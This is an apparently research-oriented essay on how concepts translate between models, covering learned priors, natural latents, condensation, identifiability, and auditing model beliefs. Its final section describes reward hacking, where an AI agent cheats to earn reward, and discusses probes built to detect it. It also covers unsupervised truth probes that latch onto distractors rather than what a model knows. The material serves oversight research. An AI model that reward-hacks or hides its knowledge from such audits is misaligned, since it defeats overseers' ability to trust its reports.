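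Demski also doubted that there is a general way to match the variables in one model with those in another. He didn't think one was necessary, because people have preferences about how to translate. Wentworth thought a general method probably exists, provided it can report failure. Given a question about ghosts, it would return an error instead of a wrong answer. Wentworth expected such errors to be fairly rare in practice, but agreed that the best solution would also need an account of what people endorse, partly because there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors.

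For the plain vault, such a method would have to return an error for "the diamond is in the vault", because the system tracks only the screen. The owner would learn that the answer depends on a prior, but would still have to choose which prior to use.

### Learning the prior

In 2020, Christiano proposed a way to apply human judgement to more data than anyone could read. He worried about how neural networks extend what they have learned to new cases. A network's design and training make it more likely to learn some patterns than others, which amounts to a prior that people might not endorse.

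Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). Suppose a network learns to recognise breeds of dog from labelled photos in which every husky is standing on snow. Two rules fit the photos equally well. One is that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves, and the other is that a photo shows a husky if its bottom half has many white pixels. Most people would find the first rule far more plausible, but the network may learn the second and then fail to recognise a husky on grass.

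Christiano's method searches for a set of background assumptions, Z, that people find plausible and that predicts the data well. If each example in the data consists of a photo x and a label y, the best Z is the one that maximises

log prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum covers every labelled example. Human judgements supply both terms. People say how plausible Z is, and how probable a label would be for a photo if Z were true. Models learn to imitate these judgements, so that a computer can evaluate many more candidates than people could. People then use the winning Z to label a random sample of the new photos, and a final model learns to imitate those labels. The networks only have to imitate people on cases like their training examples, so the step from snow to grass relies on human judgement.

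Suppose both rules give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every training photo of a husky, and do equally well on the other breeds. Their sums are then equal however many photos there are, so the training photos put both rules in the same cell and the human prior decides between them. Photos on which the rules differ could still outweigh that prior. If the rule about pixels gives "husky" a probability of 0.01 for a husky on grass, and the rule about wolves still gives it 0.9, each such photo labelled "husky" favours the rule about wolves by a factor of 90. Two of them would outweigh a human prior of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the rule about pixels.

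This method applies human judgement to everything in the data, whereas HumanAnswer uses only what a person could see. It produces what people ought to conclude from the data, so it is a method for inference or action and would not show what an existing network believes.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) notes that Z is ambiguous. Christiano wanted Z to represent many possible sets of assumptions, each with its probability, but the method is often described as a search for the single most probable set. The two can give quite different translations. Suppose that, given the data, there is a 60% chance that the right assumptions are ones that give the diamond a 0.99 probability of being there, and a 40% chance that they are ones that give it 0.50. Using only the most probable assumptions gives 0.99, while averaging gives 0.794.

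The size of Z is a more serious problem. To match a neural network, Z would have to contain a great deal of knowledge, perhaps as much as a library. Christiano suggested that people could consult it through AI assistants, or judge a debate between two AI models that quote small parts of it. That might work for labelling one photo, which needs only a few facts about dogs. But to judge how plausible Z is, people have to consider all of it together. If Z makes 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the probability that they are all true is about 0.00004. In practice the statements would depend on one another in complicated ways. Barnes suggests asking people which of two candidates is more plausible, which is easier than giving a probability, but they still have to understand both.

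*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that people also can't just judge the statements two at a time. If the statements are "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4", any two of them are both true with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the last statement is changed to "the roll is 2 or 3", any two are still both true with probability 1/4, but no roll makes all three true. A dishonest debater could therefore use correct probabilities for every pair to support a false claim about the whole set. Checking larger groups doesn't remove the problem, because similar examples exist with any number of statements.

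A claim may depend on more statements than one would hope, with no clear boundary between those that bear on it and those that don't. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a reason to think so, given by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. A language model can turn a sentence about huskies into one about ripe tomatoes through many small changes, each producing a sentence closely related to the last.

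Some knowledge may not fit into words. Barnes gives the example of protein folding and suggests that Z could be a neural network with notes explaining what its parts do. The notes might be wrong, since labelling a snow detector as a husky detector would fit the training photos just as well. A person could notice the mistake if the supposed husky detector responded without any sign of ears, a tail or fur. By 2022, Christiano had come to think that Z would have to reflect the structure of the trained network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the method might then become a kind of interpretability research, in which case the problem of choosing between several explanations of one network would return.

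Even with a good Z, the final model might not always imitate people. Suppose it learns from N human answers, then answers 10N new questions of the same kind, and gives a disastrous answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. It has about a 90% chance of giving no such answer in training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that such rare failures need a separate solution. He aimed to get the model's usual answers right in cases where people couldn't otherwise tell whether an answer was good.

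### The system's answer as evidence

People can also use a system's answer without adopting its beliefs, by treating what it reports as data. If r is the probability that the system reports for H, Bayes' rule gives

new odds of H = old odds of H × π(r | H) / π(r | not H)

The last fraction is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the report is if H is true than if it is false. All the probabilities are those of the person who receives the report. In the 1970s, Peter Morris developed this approach to human experts' opinions, and the statistician Dennis Lindley later took a similar one.

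For continuous quantities, Morris's *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977) proves that a decision-maker should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by their own, then rescale the results to sum to one. For a yes-or-no question, the same rule multiplies their odds. The owner's odds after seeing the picture are 91 to 1 and the system's are 1 to 1, so under this rule the system's report of 0.50 doesn't change the owner's odds.

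An owner who defers to the system would instead move from 0.989 to 0.50. Deferring is what Bayes' rule recommends when the owner's probability for H, given any report r, is r:

π(H | the system reports r) = r

To satisfy this condition when r is 0.50, the owner must think the system is 91 times as likely to give that report if the diamond is gone as if it is there. That could be reasonable if the system has seen everything the owner has, and inspections have shown its past reports to be reliable. It would be unreasonable if the system reports 0.50 whenever it has nothing to go on, because such reports would be about as common when the diamond is there as when it is gone.

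The owner shouldn't always adopt the system's probability, even if the system has a good record. Suppose the diamond has turned out to be there on 70% of the nights when the system reported 0.7. If the owner knows that an engineer has disconnected the camera tonight, and the system has no information about this, the owner shouldn't adopt 0.7. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* suggests for this reason that calibration can't usefully be defined without reference to the person who will use the expert's opinion.

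Morris's rule has a different weakness. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* criticises it for leaving no room for the decision-maker's beliefs about how much their own assessment and the expert's depend on each other. For example, suppose the owner and the system both start at even odds, and each moves to 4 to 1 after reading a security guard's report. If the reports came from two guards who worked independently, multiplying the odds correctly gives 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. If they read the same report, multiplying counts it twice, and the odds should stay at 4 to 1, or 0.80.

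A common compromise is to average the two probabilities, which gives 0.745 if 0.989 and 0.50 are weighted equally. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, show that a weighted average can follow from Bayes' rule when the decision-maker specifies only what they expect the experts to report on average and wants a formula that meets a consistency condition. They derive a multiplicative formula for experts whose reports are independent once we know whether the event happened. So the owner's answer could be 0.50, 0.745 or 0.989, depending on where the owner believes the system's report came from.

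### Whether a likelihood ratio leaves the expert's prior behind

An owner who doubts the system's prior might ask it for a likelihood ratio instead of a probability. The system would report how much more probable the picture is if the diamond is there than if it is gone, and the owner would multiply this ratio by their own odds. In the four-world vault, this doesn't separate the evidence from the system's prior, although it seems to.

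| | Picture of a diamond, if it is there | Picture of a diamond, if it is gone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1 | 0.01 / 0.09 ≈ 0.11 | 9 |
| System | 1 | 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82 | 1.2 |

Before seeing the picture, the owner's odds that the diamond is there are 0.91 to 0.09, or about 10 to 1. Multiplying by the owner's likelihood ratio of 9 gives 91 to 1, or a probability of 0.989. Multiplying by the system's ratio instead gives about 12 to 1, or 0.925. The results differ because "the diamond is gone" covers two worlds, one with a recording on the screen and one with an empty pedestal. To calculate how probable the picture is if the diamond is gone, the system has to weight those two worlds, and it uses its own prior to do so.

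Forensic scientists have had a similar dispute about court evidence. Many report a likelihood ratio for evidence such as a DNA match, and leave the prior odds of guilt to the judge or jury. In 2017, Steven Lund and Hari Iyer of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology argued that Bayesian theory doesn't support this practice, because it describes how a person should combine their own prior odds with their own likelihood ratio, and gives no reason to use someone else's. They also argued that experts should examine how much the ratio varies under different reasonable assumptions.

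A DNA match shows how large the variation can be. Suppose an unrelated person would match the sample with probability 1 in a million, and a brother of the suspect with probability 1 in 200. If the expert assumes that the source is either the suspect or an unrelated person, the ratio is a million. If the expert gives the brother 1% of the probability that somebody else left the sample, the ratio falls to about 19,600. The laboratory measurements are the same in both cases. A juror who has heard that the brother was in town that night might want to give him more than 1%, but can't correct the expert's ratio without knowing what the expert assumed.

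Simone Gittelson and colleagues defended the use of likelihood ratios in a 2018 response. They said Lund and Iyer were attacking a practice nobody recommends, in which a court accepts an expert's ratio without further consideration. They still considered the ratio the most informative summary of the strength of the evidence, and thought experts should present it with an account of how they arrived at it. Jurors rarely know enough genetics to calculate a ratio themselves, so they have to rely on an expert for part of it.

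Both sides want the court to see what the number is based on, so they are closer than the dispute suggests. For the vault, the system could give the probability of the picture in each of the four worlds. These probabilities are all 1 or 0, and the owner and the system agree on them. The owner can then combine them using their own weights and get 0.989. If the system has good evidence about how often thieves leave recordings, it can report that too, and the owner can decide whether it applies to this vault.

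## Concepts that different models are guaranteed to share

Even when a system reports its evidence for each possible world, the vault's owner has to weight those worlds to judge whether the diamond is there. Other concepts depend less on a prior. For example, two people who disagree about almost everything can read the same thermometer and agree on how hot the room is.

Wentworth and Lorell worked out when two agents are guaranteed to share such a concept, even if neither knows what the other's model contains. The agents make the same predictions but may explain them differently, as in Quine's argument about rival theories.

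### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose the coarse variable X has two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the readings of two instruments, and let Λ be a latent variable in somebody's model. Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent once we know its value:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ)

For example, the first 500 rolls of a loaded die help predict the next 500, but only because they reveal how the die is loaded. Someone who already knew how it was loaded would learn nothing about the next 500 from the first 500.

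Λ is redundant if either part alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of its photograph to the extent that any one patch reveals the colour.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. It also mediates between well-separated chunks, because the molecules move chaotically and the chunks' detailed states are nearly independent given the temperature. The exact state of every molecule in one chunk would also mediate, but it is not redundant, because nobody could work it out from the other chunk.

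Exact natural latents are rare. Exact redundancy means that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always agree. Unless both functions are constant, this requires some combinations of readings to have zero probability. Useful cases are therefore usually approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorems allow for small errors. They measure these errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

### Why these conditions guarantee a translation

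Their first theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. The exact case has a short proof. Let Λ be the mediator and R the redundant variable, and pick any value v that R might have. R equals v exactly when f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both do, and the two parts are independent given Λ, so

P(R = v | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = v | λ) × P(f₂(X₂) = v | λ) = P(R = v | λ)²

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so anyone who knows Λ also knows whether R equals v. The same holds for every other value of R.

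Suppose Alice uses a natural latent, and Bob uses any latent that mediates between the same two parts. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, because hers is redundant and his is a mediator. If Bob's latent is natural too, each is a function of the other, so they differ only in how they label the same possibilities.

The second theorem is that no weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ as his latent, because X₂ can't help predict X₁ once X₁ is known, and he could choose X₂ for the same reason. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever mediator Bob picks, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. In the gas example, even if Bob's latent were just the molecules in one chunk, he could still calculate the temperature from it.

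### How much error the approximate version allows

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol initially thinks a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She tosses the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, here meaning whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 tosses.

The tosses are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The first median is only approximately redundant, because the second batch sometimes has a different one. On average, someone who saw only the second batch would have about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem limits the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the bias:

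mediation error + 2 × redundancy error = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

Tracking the errors separately through the proof lowers the limit to 0.058 bits, and the true figure is about 0.041. The two medians differ about 1.8% of the time, so translating "the bias is 0.7" into "heads came up more often" will almost always be right.

But these figures are averages over all the coins Carol might have. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. If the coin is perfectly fair, knowing its bias doesn't help you guess which side came up more often, and the uncertainty is almost a full bit. So the average error can be small even when the error in an unusual case is large, as happened with the owner and the neighbour who disagreed about a black screen.

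### Why the prior drops out

If a human concept H depends only on an exactly redundant variable, every cell of X lies entirely inside or outside H, so the within-cell weights do not affect the probability of H.

This result requires only that H be a function of X₁ and X₂ together, which is a weaker condition than redundancy. "The two thermometers disagree" is such a concept, and no prior affects it once we have both readings. But Bob might track only the first thermometer, and then he couldn't tell from his model whether they disagree. Redundancy makes a concept available even in models that keep only part of the information.

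In approximate cases, the prior can come back through the measurement of the error. Suppose two cameras point at the diamond, and a thief who tampers with one always tampers with the other. The owner and a neighbour have these priors:

| World | Both screens show | Owner's prior | Neighbour's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | a diamond | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Diamond gone, both cameras tampered with | a diamond | 0.01 | 0.46 |
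| Diamond gone, both cameras intact | an empty pedestal | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The owner and the neighbour make identical predictions about the screens, so they agree as the theorem requires. Under the owner's prior, seeing one screen leaves an average of about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, so "the diamond is present" looks nearly redundant. Under the neighbour's prior, it leaves 0.92 bits, and the concept is far from redundant. They could therefore honestly disagree about the owner's report that the concept almost satisfies the conditions.

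"The screens show a diamond" would be an exact natural latent for both models, because either screen reveals it and, once we know it, neither screen gives any more information about the other. This is the variable the theorem guarantees they share.

### When cameras fail separately

The diamond does better if tampering with one camera has no connection with tampering with the other. Suppose the diamond is present with probability 0.91. If it is gone, each camera has a one in nine chance of showing a recording, independently of the other. The presence of the diamond now mediates exactly between the screens, and the screens sometimes disagree, which gives away how often tampering happens. If t is the chance that a camera shows a recording when the diamond is gone, then

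P(first shows a diamond, second shows an empty pedestal) / P(both show an empty pedestal) = t / (1 − t)

Here the two probabilities are about 0.0089 and 0.0711. Their ratio is one eighth, so t is one ninth. Dividing 0.0711 by (1 − t)² then gives a probability of 0.09 that the diamond is gone. Anyone who shares the predictions and accepts the independence assumption must reach the same numbers, so no disagreement about the prior remains.

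Adding independent cameras also brings the concept closer to redundant. With two groups of three independent cameras, seeing one group leaves about 0.002 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. If a thief always tampers with all the cameras at once, adding more doesn't reduce the uncertainty, which stays at 0.08 bits for the owner and 0.92 bits for the neighbour.

However, the screens don't show whether the cameras fail independently. A third person might assign probability 0.81 to the diamond being present, 0.10 to a thief having fooled both cameras at once, and 0.09 to the diamond being gone with independent tampering. This person makes exactly the same predictions for the two cameras as before, but the presence of the diamond no longer mediates for them, because a thief who fools both cameras links the screens in a way that the diamond's absence doesn't explain. So the agreement in the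 previous case depended on both people assuming mediation, and if they differ about that, they are back to disagreeing over priors.

### Same predictions, same parts

The theorems also require the two agents to have the same predictive distribution over X₁ and X₂, although they may disagree about other observations. People who watch the same data for long enough may come close to this, by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem on merging opinions. But close may not be enough, a problem Wentworth and Lorell themselves raised in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

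Two models can assign nearly the same probabilities and still have different latents. Suppose two recorders each store ten million random-looking bits. Alice thinks the recordings are independent. Bob agrees, except that he gives a one in a million chance that the second recording is a copy of the first. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most one in a million. Alice needs no latent variable, because in her model the recordings share no information. Bob has a natural latent. Its value is usually "no copying", but if the second recording is a copy, its value is the full ten million bits. This latent has an average information content of about 10 bits, and nothing in Alice's model corresponds to it. In practice they would rarely notice the difference, because it comes entirely from a case that Bob considers very unlikely.

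The agents must also divide the observations in the same way. Suppose one person compares what two cameras show at the same moment, while another compares what one camera shows in the morning and in the evening. The first might find a natural latent in whether the lights are on, while the second is more likely to find one in something lasting, such as the colour of the walls. Both concepts are good, but the theorems don't guarantee that either person can express the other's.

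### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the parts share. Most models also contain variables that matter to only some observations. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers systems of such latent variables.

Abram Demski explains the theory in a 2025 review, *Condensation*, by imagining an information desk. Each visitor brings one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook labelled with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible.

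Suppose the questions are "What does camera 1 show?" and "What does camera 2 show?" Each answer has two bits. One records whether the vault's light is on, which is the same for both cameras, and the other records a random flicker that differs between them.

| How the information is organised | Text fetched for one question | Text fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook for each camera | 2 bits | 4 bits |
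| One notebook for everything | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| A shared notebook for the light, and one for each flicker | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Least possible | 2 bits | 3 bits |

The first method stores the light twice, and the second makes the clerk fetch an unrequested flicker. The second would be good enough for ordinary compression because it uses the fewest bits in total. Only the third method reaches the minimum in both columns.

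In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and the questions are "given variables". The score for a set of questions is

score = Σ H(notebook | the notebooks above it)

where the sum covers every notebook the clerk fetches, and H(· | ·) here means remaining uncertainty in bits. The notebooks above a given one have all its labels and at least one more. The clerk always has them to hand when fetching the lower one, so the lower one doesn't need to repeat their contents. The score can never be less than the information in the answers themselves. If it equals that minimum for every set of questions, Eisenstat calls the result a perfect condensation.

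Suppose two people each find a perfect condensation for the same given variables. Eisenstat proves that any notebook in one system, together with everything above it, contains the same information as the corresponding collection in the other system. The two people must have the same probabilities for the answers, but the result holds regardless of which questions visitors ask most often, because a perfect condensation is the best possible for every question.

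The light in the example is also a natural latent, since either camera reveals it and the flickers are independent. In general, a natural latent gives a two-level condensation, with the shared variable at the top and each part's remaining details below. Condensation extends this to a hierarchy, so in a model of many cameras, one notebook might describe the whole building, another a single room, and a third a scratch on one lens.

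### When condensation is imperfect

Some data have no good condensation. Suppose three indicator lights switch on and off at random, except that the number of lights on is always even. Any two lights are independent, but together they determine the third. Each light therefore has one bit of information, while any two have two bits, as do all three. A perfect condensation would have to meet the minimum for all seven possible sets of questions. The resulting equations give one bit to each notebook shared by two lights and minus one bit to the notebook shared by all three, which is impossible.

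In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat describes how agreement weakens when condensation is only "almost perfect". The definition limits the number of latents, requires any large enough group of relevant observations to nearly determine each latent, and allows only small departures from the independence that a perfect condensation has. How closely two such systems match then depends on whether their latents are well separated, meaning that different latents bear on clearly different sets of observations:

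| Well separated | How the latents correspond |
|---|---|
| Both systems | One to one |
| Only one system | Each latent in that system matches a group in the other |
| Neither system | A small set of latents in one system determines each latent in the other |

A random walk, such as a counter that goes up or down by one each second, shows why one-to-one matching can fail. One person summarises the counter's path by recording its value halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another divides the time at slightly different points. Both summaries are well organised, but few of the values in one appear in the other. To estimate a value in the first summary, the second person has to combine a few of their own from nearby times.

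Something similar may happen with ordinary objects. Eisenstat considers a tree in a picture, with one latent for its overall position and others for its branches. If a branch is much smaller than the tree, the rest of the picture is enough to determine the tree's position, and the two kinds of latent separate cleanly. If the branch is nearly as large as the tree, they can overlap. Two good models might then agree about the picture as a whole but divide the information differently between the tree and the branch.

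When two cameras that fail together watch a diamond, the best condensation leaves out whether the diamond is there. The score rewards a latent for helping to answer questions about the given variables, and "the screens show a diamond" already answers every question about the screens. Also recording whether the diamond was there would worsen the score by 0.08 bits under the owner's prior, or 0.92 under the neighbour's, without helping to answer any of these questions.

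The owner could put it back by making "Is the diamond there?" one of the given variables, which Eisenstat's theory allows. But Demski notes in *Condensation and relevance* that condensation and natural latents both start from a few variables that already correspond between the agents, and derive further shared concepts from them. If the diamond is one of those starting variables, somebody has already solved the translation problem for it. The theories are more useful when the agents can start from something easier, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

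### Learning concepts from varied environments

Other work uses variety in the data to limit how much two models can differ. For example, if two models make the same predictions in both winter and summer, their latent variables can differ in fewer ways than if they agree only in winter. Statisticians call a latent variable identifiable when such agreement determines it, up to some harmless relabelling.

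Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, give a general account of how this works. In their main example, each environment a changes the probabilities of a hidden concept c, and a fixed but unknown function turns c into an observation. They compare each environment with a reference environment a₀:

Δₐ(c) = log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀)

If two models predict the same observations in every environment studied, some map τ connects their concepts, and the comparison must come out the same in both:

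Δ′ₐ(c) = Δₐ(τ(c))

Rewriting a concept in new coordinates changes its probability density by the same factor in every environment, so the factor cancels when we subtract.

In the main example, Δₐ is a linear function of c plus a constant, so each new environment supplies a linear equation connecting the two models' concepts. With enough environments that differ in enough ways, these equations force τ to have the form τ(c) = Mc + b. If there is a single hidden quantity, the models' concepts can then differ only in the way Celsius and Fahrenheit do. If there are two, such as temperature and humidity, one model could still use a mixture of them, such as temperature plus half the humidity, and separating the two requires stronger assumptions.

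If the environments differ too little, only part of the concept is identifiable. Suppose the seasons change the temperature of the vault but not the humidity. The models' representations of temperature must then be the same up to a change of scale, but their representations of humidity can differ substantially. Agreement also does not automatically extend to a new environment. Yi and colleagues point out that if nothing connects the new environment to those already studied, two models can match on all the old ones and make different predictions for the new one. They prove that agreement does extend when the effects of different environments combine in a suitably linear way and the new environment is a combination of old ones.

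Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, rely on comparisons between classes instead of assuming a particular family of distributions. In one of their examples, sharks are predators with sleek bodies, turtles have shells, and both live in the ocean. Comparing the two can separate "shell", which only turtles have, from "predator" and "sleek body", which only sharks have. But it cannot separate "predator" from "sleek body", because sharks have both and turtles have neither.

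Adding a sleek fish that eats only algae would solve this. The general condition, which Zheng and colleagues call structural diversity, is that each concept has a group of classes in which only one class has the concept, and every other concept appears in at least one of the remaining classes. For "predator", the group is the shark, the turtle and the fish. Only the shark is a predator, and each of the other concepts (having a shell, having a sleek body and living in the ocean) applies to the turtle or the fish. If every dog breed in a dataset barked and had fur, comparing breeds could not separate barking from fur. The guarantee would still hold for other concepts that vary enough.

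These results apply to a wide range of data, but both models assume that different hidden states always produce different observations. In the vault, a real diamond and a perfect recording of one produce the same picture, so the assumption fails for exactly the worlds that make translation depend on a prior. Yi and colleagues allow noisy observations, as long as the noise never makes two different distributions of hidden states look the same.

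### From a shared variable to a word

Even if a concept passes these tests and the system has a variable that corresponds to it, someone still has to find out which variable that is. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate have to do the "hard work" of finding out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

The identifiability theorems leave the same task. Zheng and colleagues recover concepts only up to their order and an invertible change in each one, so the theorems don't establish which variable should be called "predator". For a yes-or-no concept, an invertible change can also swap "yes" and "no". In their experiments with pictures of clothes, they varied one recovered variable at a time and looked at what changed. Varying one of the variables for pullovers made the sleeves longer, so they called it "sleeve length". This method works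 well when people can see a variable's effect, but less well for something like whether a camera's footage is accurate.

A word may also cover many natural latents. The redness of a marker pen might be a natural latent over parts of the pen, and the redness of a car one over parts of the car. In *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, Wentworth and Lorell ask what makes these latents the same concept. They prove that a latent that is robustly natural over a mixture of distributions is also natural over each distribution in the mixture, but they leave the connection with redness for later work.

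We also have little evidence about how many human concepts pass the tests. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that work on natural latents keeps using the same few examples, mainly gases, dogs, biased coins, trees and simple models of magnets, and is often vague about how the mathematics applies to them. This work rarely deals with friendship, loyalty or goodness, although people who worry about AI often care most about such concepts. The essay proposes a list of test cases that runs from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. One reader suggested adding chairs, which vary in shape and may have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. If so, an agent that never sits might have no use for the concept. Demski and Eisenstat also want more worked examples of condensation, and Eisenstat describes his own dice example as artificial.

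When the tests succeed, they make the remaining work much easier. Suppose the system has ten yes-or-no latents that vary independently, and each is "yes" half the time. A person's word might refer to any of the ten or its opposite, which gives 20 candidates. Each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so after ten examples there is less than a 2% chance that any wrong candidate survives. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's observation that babies learn words from very few examples. But latents do not always vary independently. "The diamond is there" and "the screen shows a diamond" agree whenever nobody has touched the camera, so examples from those times can't show which one the owner meant.

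## Auditing what a model believes

An auditor who wants to know what a language model believes often has the same problem the vault's owner had with labelled examples. Several features of the model agree in every case the auditor has checked. The auditor's method still favours one of them, and that bias acts as a prior even if nobody has written it down.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and predicts one thing from them, such as whether the sentence the model just read is true. Researchers usually train probes on examples with known answers, but the people who supply the answers pass their mistakes on to the probe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train probes without these answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its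 negation have opposite truth values.

The method turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers record the model's activations for both texts and remove the average difference between texts that end in "yes" and texts that end in "no". The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, and training adjusts the probe to minimise a loss, summed over all the questions:

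loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term penalises pairs of probabilities that don't sum to one. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give zero.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average 4% more accurate than the models' answers. They also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to answer wrongly, so the method seemed to separate the knowledge stored in a model from its written answers.

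A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that this loss can't identify knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as having an even number of letters, a probe can give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question, which is the best possible loss. Twenty questions allow 2²⁰ sets of answers, just over a million, and each set has a probe with a perfect score. The paper also proved, for a slightly corrected loss, that any probe can be changed to give any other set of answers without changing its loss.

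In practice, the probe is too simple a function of the activations to produce most of these answers. Which of the remaining ones it learns depends on which features are prominent in the activations, how the researcher worded the prompt, and the probe's random initialization. These act as a prior over features, and there is no general reason to expect that prior to favour truth.

Farquhar and colleagues showed the effect in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, using positive and negative film reviews. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Other probes, which differed only in their random starting values, did not.

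In a more realistic version, each prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another, the prompts explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't give her answer to the question being tested. Nearly half the probes still gave Alice's answer when the question was about a company. Even these results are open to interpretation, because the probe in the first Alice experiment might have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, as Farquhar and colleagues point out.

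Stricter consistency conditions might exclude "Banana", but they would be less useful for excluding Alice. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs could be about as consistent as the model's own.

In these experiments, probes trained on labelled examples worked well. But labels help only if they distinguish between the features a probe might learn. Suppose an auditor has labels from 1,000 nights at the vault, and on ten of them a thief stole the diamond and made the screen show a recording of it. A probe that tracks only what the screen shows is right on 99% of nights, and one that tracks the diamond is right on 100%. The scores are close, even though the first probe is wrong on every night with a theft. An auditor should therefore stage more thefts and report accuracy on them separately.

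Labels are easier to get for behaviour than for belief. In reward hacking, an AI agent earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and describes probes that can detect it in real time. An auditor can often confirm cheating from an agent's files and commands, but the signal alone doesn't show whether the agent knows it is cheating. The signal might represent the broken rule or just something common in tasks where cheating is easy. Comparing honest and dishonest attempts at the same task would help distinguish these explanations.

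Some tools look for concepts without being trained on a particular question. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses a linear map to read out the concepts in a model's intermediate calculations. It gives little or no weight to groups of activations that produce poor readouts, and it filters out spurious words. In early tests, the new version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original did. But any such filter depends on a standard for what counts as spurious, and along with the noise it might remove a concept that people don't have.

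### Turning activations into text

An explainer model is a language model that turns the internal activations of another model, the target, into text. Its output can include information that an auditor didn't think to ask about, unlike the output of a probe trained on one question. Some methods insert one of the target's activations into the explainer's calculations and have it complete a sentence such as "The name of the city is". Others train the explainer to answer questions about activations, and researchers call these explainers activation oracles.

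*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method using two models that start as copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those passages and tries to recover the activation. The verbaliser earns more reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. Anthropic explains that researchers use reconstruction as a substitute for accuracy because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so they can't check the text directly.

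The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to use the ordinary meaning of the words rather than a hidden code. But a good reconstruction doesn't show that every sentence in the text is true.

The prior enters before this training begins. Without preparation, copies of the target wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They say this request "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases.

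Later training need not remove those biases. It includes a penalty that discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier writing. In the standard form of such a penalty, if training reached its optimum, the probability of writing an explanation z would be

trained probability of z = starting probability of z × exp(reward of z / β) / constant

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Two explanations that lead to equally good reconstructions have the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. Suppose the reconstructor produces the same activation from "the diamond is in the vault" as from "the screen shows a diamond". If the verbaliser began nine times as likely to write the first, it would still be nine times as likely after training. In the same way, data about the screen left the owner's within-cell weights unchanged. Real training only approximates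 this optimum, but it has no direct reason to correct the ratio.

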